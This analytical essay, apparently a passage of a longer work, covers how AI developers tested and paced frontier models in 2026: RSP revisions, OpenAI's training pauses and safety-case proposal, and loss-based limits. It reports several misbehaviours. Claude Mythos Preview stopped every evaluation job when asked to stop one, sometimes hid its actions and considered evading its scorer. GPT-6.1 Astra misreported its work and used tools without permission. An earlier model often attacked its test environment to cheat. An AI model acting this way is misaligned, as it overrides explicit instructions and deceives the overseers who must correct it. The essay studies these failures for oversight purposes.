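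Filtering might work less well for the hypothetical frontier model, which trains on 30 times as much text as the models in "Deep Ignorance". A filter that misses the same share of dangerous documents would let through 30 times as many. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology that remains. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work. Tice and colleagues do too, although they cite research by Ji and colleagues which suggests that larger models retain what they learned in pretraining more firmly.

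A frontier developer could test the second result on its own model without repeating the whole run. If adding documents in the last 1% of training works nearly as well as adding them throughout, the developer could continue training twice from the same late checkpoint, once with the documents and once without. For the hypothetical run, each continuation would cost about $1.4 million. Testing filtering would mean repeating almost the whole run, because the developer would have to restart from a checkpoint saved before the model first processed the unwanted text, which usually appears very early in training on ordinary web data.

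## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra (2026): testing models while fine-tuning continues

Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't retrain their largest models of 2026 to find out what a change did, as researchers can with small models. They also had little time to test each version, because fine-tuning soon produced another. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were so good at finding security flaws that the companies restricted access to them or to their strongest cyber abilities. In the same year, each company saw one of its models misbehave in internal use in ways that earlier testing hadn't led the company to expect.

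### Testing by compute and by calendar

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the policy's second version, quotes both rules.

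Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the arithmetic, adopting it triples effective compute. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and quadruples about every six months.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's 58-day run will end with ten times the effective compute of the last model it tested. A fourfold interval then requires one test during the run, on day 23. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, originally set a twofold interval, according to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. A twofold interval would add tests on days 12 and 46. OpenAI also planned to fine-tune the model for each dangerous ability before testing it, which gives a better idea of what other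 people could get the model to do.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that a fourfold interval between tests might be too wide. Olsson and colleagues had found that in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did) emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability might appear over a threefold increase, between two tests. The finding shows that such a jump is possible, but it covers only one ability, and nobody knows how many others appear as quickly.

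Compute works much less well as a guide to when to test during fine-tuning. DeepSeek's R1 solved twice as many contest problems as V3, and the training that produced it from V3 cost about 5% as much as V3's own training. A rule requiring a test each time compute doubles or quadruples would not have required one after R1's training, so developers need the calendar-based rule to catch such gains.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened that interval from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. The critique called the change a weakening and objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, not to do one at least every six months.

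The quality of the tests mattered as much as their timing. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team conceded that earlier tests had involved "significant under-elicitation", meaning the models could do clearly more than the testers had got them to do. He considered the risk low because the models were still far from the danger thresholds, but that defence gets weaker as models approach them.

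The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no group of testers can find everything that internet users will find after a model's release, and that developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for this. GPT-3 supports his argument, since its best-known hidden ability was discovered about two years after OpenAI described the model.

### The February 2026 rewrite

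Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February. The new version centers on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine. Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4, in force since July, has the same main chapters.

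The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

A Risk Report covers every model that is public when the report appears. It covers a model in internal use only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Anthropic therefore has to judge a model's risks when internal use begins, though its staff have barely used it. Staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, according to *Section 1*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card (the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests).

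### A day of tests before internal use

Anthropic held that version back for a 24-hour alignment review before letting it work as an agent on the company's systems, through tools such as its programming assistant Claude Code. This was the first time the company had required such a review before internal use. A review is useful because an agent can delete files, stop other people's jobs or copy data, while a model that only answers questions can do little harm inside a company.

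During those 24 hours, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the card, gives three examples:

- The team tested whether the model might copy its own parameters out of the company.
- It checked for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.
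- It gave the model a week's worth of real prompts that staff had sent to coding agents, and monitored what it did with them.

Replaying real prompts is a good way to make a short test resemble actual use. But a day is too short to find rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent tasks is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Yue and colleagues used this formula for success in repeated attempts, and here it is applied to failure. The table uses two invented figures, 1,000 tasks in a day's review and 100,000 in the first weeks of internal use.

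| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of seeing it in review | Chance of seeing it in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 63% | almost 100% |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 10% | almost 100% |
| Once in 100,000 tasks | 1% | 63% |
| Once in a million tasks | 0.1% | 10% |

So even a careful review would probably miss a fault that the staff then run into several times.

Anthropic found rare faults in Mythos Preview while using it internally. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the model was more reliable and better aligned than any before it, so staff used it widely and often gave it more freedom and less supervision. When it failed, it could take reckless measures to finish a difficult task. For instance, when somebody asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all of them across the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful. In rare cases, earlier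 versions seemed to hide what they had done.

Greater reliability can thus make the remaining failures more serious, because people stop checking the model's work and let it do more.

Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic calls the final model "greatly improved" but adds that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent". Further training may well have reduced these behaviours, but the final version had also been in use for less time. A model that is no safer but has done a tenth as many tasks will, on average, cause a tenth as many incidents.

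Tests are also less reliable if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that it reflected the possibility of being in a test, without the output mentioning it, in about 29% of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. If a model behaves better when this happens, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

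Anthropic (2026) published its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Three days later it corrected the report to make clear that attempts to defeat its monitoring system had covered only one key component.

Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this restriction, so a policy with scheduled tests and written thresholds can still leave an important release decision to the company's judgement.

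### From the August pause to the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2026 models changed even faster. The dates below include only the events that affected the training and release of its largest models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI describes failures of a long-running model in internal use |
| 7 August | It can't rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
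| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | It pauses training of its most capable models again |
| 28 September | It shelves GPT-6.1 Astra and proposes safety cases for training |
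| November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI had trained the July model for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered, as the company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, turned the failures into new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A long task gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted, so tests that use only short tasks can miss faults that would appear in a long session.

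OpenAI had tested Astra for only a few days when it concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models for this reason.

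Training was already under review because of a July security incident involving other OpenAI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it made its research systems safer and expanded its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer and used smaller runs to look for evidence that the training would produce a well-behaved model.

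OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but did not give a figure. If the hypothetical developer left all 50,000 chips idle for two weeks, it would lose about $34 million at rental prices. A real company would give many of those chips other work, so its loss would come mostly from the delay. The new monitoring permanently increases compute use. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the compute of the model activity it covers, and much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to that kind of activity.

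By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of working with known security flaws, which meant the test could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On that test Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

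In a simulated test of whether a model would cheat by attacking the systems around it instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. At release, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

The large run that OpenAI had restarted six days before releasing GPT-6 Astra was for future versions of Astra, so the company was already working on the model's successor at release.

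### GPT-6.1 Astra, the version that got worse

In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after another security incident. A few days later it announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was a separate case and not one of the paused models. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. She said it sometimes used outside tools and services without permission when that might be unsafe.

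The release of GPT-6 Astra and this announcement were only 25 days apart. OpenAI had learned little from one version's good results about how the next would behave. A developer can lose an earlier improvement when it trains for something else. When DeepSeek trained its model on a first set of readable examples, for instance, the model's mathematics score fell by 19 points. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, even if the next version has almost the same name.

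OpenAI hoped to make later models in the GPT-6 series by putting GPT-6.1's base model through more reinforcement learning. Being able to reuse the base model is the main advantage of training in two stages. If the hypothetical developer had found such a fault, it could have kept its $139 million base model and repeated only the fine-tuning, which would have cost about $7 million at DeepSeek's ratio of 5%. The largest American companies spend a bigger but unpublished share on fine-tuning.

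Keeping the base model makes sense only if the fault came from fine-tuning. Experiments on small models by Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining text can also influence how a model behaves after fine-tuning. If GPT-6.1's dishonesty partly came from its base model, further reinforcement learning might hide the problem without removing it. OpenAI could investigate by putting the same base model through a different second stage of training and repeating the tests, which is much cheaper than pretraining again.

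Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on CNBC that the decision was a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers who want an agent to follow instructions and people worried about losing control of AI both have reason to want such a model held back. But a developer loses its commercial reason to hold a model back when the model's faults are too rare for customers to notice, or when they harm people who aren't its customers.

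On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which described its work on "Resuming frontier training with stronger defenses". GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It was again rated Critical in cybersecurity. It was also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

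A new kind of risk appeared in OpenAI's public models less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Under the time limits in Anthropic's original rules, a company that tested in early September would not have had to test again until December. Under those in the 2024 rules, it could have waited until March. Companies also test before they release a model, but a developer that relied only on the time limits would have missed both the fault in GPT-6.1 and the new rating of GPT-6.2.

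### A safety case before the run continues

OpenAI responded by tying its checks to the training run itself. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will one day amount to a safety case, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. In earlier work on safety cases, Anthropic followed the UK AI Safety Institute in defining one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

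卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team documents how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run.
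4. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a problem that undermines the argument, the company prepares to pause every run that depends on it.
5. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause, for instance by removing one part of the training and repeating it. The company then publishes what it found.

OpenAI would also keep the programs that score a model's answers from seeing its written reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model could learn to leave out its bad intentions, and monitors would lose a useful warning sign. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal such intentions anyway. In one training episode described by IST, Mythos Preview considered how to hide its actions from the program scoring it, but didn't mention this in its visible reasoning.

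The proposal deals with the weakness of fixed intervals, because a new run needs a new argument even if the last one ended a week ago. It is harder to say what evidence should be enough. Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

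(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure might still fail in 0.3% of tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 daily failures. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both. The finding about Mythos Preview's suspicions makes the second assumption doubtful. No developer can run enough tests to rule out very rare disasters, so there a safety case has to rest mostly on containment and on understanding the model.

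OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects rigorous ones to be harder to make for AI than for aeroplanes, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider system, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers.

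Thezvi thought the full list would be a great improvement but still wouldn't be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocked it. This is sensible because blocked attempts are far more common than successful ones, so counting them shows earlier and more precisely whether a new version has become worse.

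### What testers have time to learn

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, which gave outside experts about seven months to study it before its release. OpenAI changed the model during that time, but much of what the experts learned still applied to the released version. In 2026, a tester who needed seven months to study GPT-6 Astra would have finished long after GPT-6.2 replaced it.

Some of what testers learn stays true for longer, because versions made from the same base model share most of what it learned in pretraining. If the base model knows the relevant science, every version probably does, so testers could check for such knowledge once per base model. But each new version can differ in how often it succeeds, whether it asks permission and whether it tells the truth about its actions, so developers need quick tests of these that they can repeat.

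OpenAI repeats some of its tests in this way, checking again for each launch that old methods of getting round its safeguards no longer work. This can reveal faults that have returned, but not new kinds of fault, such as those staff discovered by using the long-running model in July.

Waiting longer before using new models would help more. In November, Anthropic said that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. If testers ran 1,000 tasks a day, their chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would rise from 10% after one day to 75% after 14. Anthropic doesn't have to use the wait for such tests, and work on safety, alignment and security is exempt from it. But the rule still gives researchers time to find a fault before the model has helped to build its successor.

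### Are the pauses long enough?

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's parameters and better alignment, and that no incident had forced the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

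The delay to Anthropic's progress is probably shorter than six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued during the pause, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If efficiency improves threefold a year, six weeks of research would reduce the compute needed for the same result by about 12%. On a seven-month run, that saves 25 days, more than half of the delay. The saving would be smaller if the researchers Anthropic moved from capabilities to safety would otherwise have found some of those improvements.

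Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pause. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. In its prospectus, Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The author accepts that the schedule probably changed in some way, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

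A developer with two training stages can postpone pretraining for weeks and keep releasing improved versions of its existing base model. Pausing pretraining delays the next large improvement, while pausing reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did in August, affects the models that customers will get within weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group, welcomed Amodei's essay but argued that delays on this scale are far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause as soon as possible and an attempt at an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Testing a 2026 model cannot settle their disagreement about how soon anyone will know how to align much more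 capable models.

The companies say that they can't slow down much alone. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed limits for every developer. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each agreed level of capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass.

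Amodei wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each training run and before the company uses the model internally. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. They could then see the training schedule and the results for each checkpoint, and check dates that outsiders currently cannot verify.

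## OpenAI's pretraining losses (2026): what one number tells a developer

On 22 November 2026, eight days before it proposed limits for every developer, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that developers should compare their base models by loss and base such limits on it, agreeing on values that none of them will go below until safety methods catch up. He also published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, figures that developers normally keep secret.

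According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed snapshot of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. The values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from a reply published on 4 December by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

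| Base model | Date | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects more new abilities | | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50 to 51% |

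Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2.5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart ends with an unreleased model whose loss is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Perplexity fell from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to about 2.1 for the mathematics model. The loss is an average per token, so even a small difference multiplies over a longer text. With a loss difference of 0.15 per token, the mathematics model is e^(0.15 × 100), or about 3.3 million, times as likely as GPT-4 to produce exactly the same typical 100-token passage.

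The average can also hide a large improvement on a few difficult tokens. Much of a program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, is easy to predict from the lines above. Suppose 90% of the tokens are easy, with a loss of 0.3, and the rest are hard, with a loss of 6.4. The average is then 0.91. If the loss on the hard tokens falls to 4.9 and the loss on the easy ones stays the same, the average falls to 0.76. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token in the hard cases has risen from 0.17% to 0.74%, more than fourfold.

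### Pachocki's argument for watching the loss

Pachocki thinks that models gain new abilities mainly from pretraining, that prompts and fine-tuning then elicit them, and that loss measures how well pretraining has gone. Many research teams have worked for years to lower this loss, and he says that doing so still consistently improves general ability.

He then matches abilities to losses. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, and models with losses below 0.8 have developed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those losses. Ordinary tests become useless as models improve, because old models score near zero on new tests and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. He expects loss to stay informative for longer because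 every model has one.

Pachocki's main example of a sudden change is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and it began getting solutions one after another when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks that pretraining research could speed up in the same way as soon as 2027. That would create a feedback loop, since models that are better at research could find ways to train still better models. OpenAI's loss already fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

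He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range would be about half the fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76. He doesn't know what the abilities will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, and the main methods of checking their alignment to work less well.

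Pachocki therefore proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. PYMNTS noted that he did not set a first limit or a date.

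A limit on loss would have some practical advantages. Developers measure loss throughout pretraining and can often forecast it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a company would usually know before spending much money whether a run would cross the limit. The company also wouldn't have to guess which dangerous abilities to look for.

Compute is easier to count, but a limit on compute doesn't account for better training methods. Tenobrus, who works at the AI testing organisation METR but was speaking for himself, made this point in a comment that thezvi quotes. He wasn't sure perplexity was the right measure for a limit, but thought it much better than compute alone. Anthropic's figures support his view. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Most of those runs therefore probably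 cost less than the hypothetical $139 million run, unless reinforcement learning made up a large share of them.

### What improved while the loss stood still

Thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from fine-tuning and the change to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

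A shortage of chips helps explain the flat stretch in losses. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that continuing to scale up pretraining at the earlier rate would have used around half of them for three months. A company can also use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model, so a flat loss doesn't prove that pretraining research had stalled. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help to distinguish stalled research from better methods.

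Kaplan was first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

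| Model | Loss of the base model | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable.

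The same table partly supports Pachocki. Of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which both lacked the long reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3, the model with the lower loss scored ten points higher. So loss may predict ability fairly well among models that get the same kind of fine-tuning. For a safety limit, an upper bound on capabilities matters more than a lower bound, but Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

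Pachocki had already listed this weakness, and gave the example that reasoning in writing doesn't lower a model's loss. When developers measure loss on a text that contains "37 × 48 = 1776", the model has to assign a probability to the answer right after the equals sign. A reasoning model might get the answer right every time if it could write out the steps first, but the loss measures only its immediate guess.

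A limit on loss could also encourage developers to shift work to the second stage. They could stop pretraining just above the limit and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan fears could be less safe because of reward hacking. Pachocki acknowledges that the boundary between the stages can blur. For example, a company might continue ordinary next-token training on program code and call it fine-tuning.

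Measuring the loss again after fine-tuning wouldn't reliably solve this. Fine-tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate, so a model can become more useful while its loss on ordinary text gets worse.

Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which also included other measurements. Pachocki didn't say which ones or how much weight each should have.

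### Does a lower loss cause the new abilities?

OpenAI's results in mathematics came after the loss fell to 0.76, but reinforcement learning and many other things were improving at the same time. Thezvi accepts that the jump happened and asks how much the lower loss contributed to it. Pachocki's account doesn't include a comparison that could show this.

OpenAI could use checkpoints from a single pretraining run to test whether better pretraining explains a model's success on unsolved problems. It would take checkpoints with losses of, say, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.76, give each the same reinforcement learning and test them on the same problems. If only the last one solved many of them, better pretraining would be the likely cause. If the first did nearly as well, OpenAI should look for the cause in its fine-tuning. The test would be expensive, but much cheaper than pretraining three separate models.

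The exact loss values are also doubtful as thresholds. Pachocki links productive written reasoning to GPT-4, but Kojima and colleagues had got it from an older OpenAI model before GPT-4 finished training. GPT-4 was better at reasoning, but the ability didn't begin at a loss of 0.91.

Even if lower loss brings new abilities, nobody has shown how to tell which ability appears at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, pointed out that no one had predicted where the abilities would fall on OpenAI's chart. One possible explanation, from an older forum discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, is that the smooth curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate jumps.

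Suppose learning any one skill lowers the loss by 0.0003. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then mean the model had learned 500 skills, but the loss would be the same whichever 500 they were. A developer could therefore forecast a loss of 0.69 perfectly and still not know whether the model was about to learn how to break into computers.

Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore vague. He gives a reason to expect surprises, and to have better monitoring ready before they come, but a safety team can't use the forecast to decide what to test. It would also be hard to disprove, because almost any powerful model will be able to do something new.

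### Comparing losses between companies

A limit for the whole industry has to mean the same thing at each company. But most developers use different tokenizers, and the tokenizer changes the loss even on the same text. In the invented example below, two models process the same 12,000 bytes of code.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 1.00 |
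| Total bits needed to encode the text | 4,617 | 4,328 |
| Bits per byte | 0.385 | 0.361 |

Model B has the higher loss per token because its tokens are longer, but it predicts the text better. To convert loss per token to bits per byte, a developer multiplies it by the number of tokens, then divides by the number of bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said companies might need to report bits per byte for their losses to be comparable, and that they would also need different test sets.

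The tokenizer may even affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the chart would then show less progress after GPT-4 than OpenAI had made.

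Small differences in loss matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. At that rate, an error of 0.01 in the loss is as large as the effect of doubling the compute.

By the same rough calculation, lowering GPT-4.5's loss to 0.76 with more compute alone would take about a thousand times as much, which no company could have bought by 2026. Most of the fall must therefore have come from better methods or better data, unless the measurements overstate it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

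Random error probably can't explain a fall this large. If individual token losses have a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 100,000 independent tokens would give the average to within about 0.006. Tokens in code aren't independent, so the true error would be larger, but testing all the models on the same snapshot should reduce the error in comparing them. Bias is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI may have chosen designs for years partly because they did well on this code, or newer training data may include more programs that resemble it.

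Microsoft's result makes the artefact explanation somewhat less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on the same test set and got a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so these losses are directly comparable. So a model from another company can reach a much lower loss on OpenAI's code than GPT-4 did. But Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, so the two companies' methods may not be fully independent.

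MAI-2 Base appears to be the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2. Microsoft pretrained it in 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. If each chip costs $4 an hour, twice the rate used here for the older H100, pretraining cost about $58 million. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced Sol as the company's new flagship on 9 July, and Microsoft's base model had a similar loss about three months later. Microsoft was still fine-tuning its model in October. Comparing the two finished products will help show how much their abilities can differ when their base models have almost the same loss.

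Pachocki warns that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so even agreeing on how to measure loss wouldn't settle how much a given fall matters. The table uses two invented values for that minimum and shows what share of the avoidable loss, the part above the minimum, each step removes.

| Floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 44% |

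The next step is clearly smaller than the last one if the floor is low, but almost as large if the floor is high, even though the loss falls only half as far. Pachocki expects small falls in loss to bring larger gains in ability close to the floor, so evenly spaced limits could allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee true answers, a point PYMNTS attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. If people often repeat a falsehood, a model can lower its loss by predicting that falsehood. GPT-4's base model, for example, had a lower loss than GPT-3.5 but was only slightly better on a test of popular falsehoods.

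### What other developers would measure

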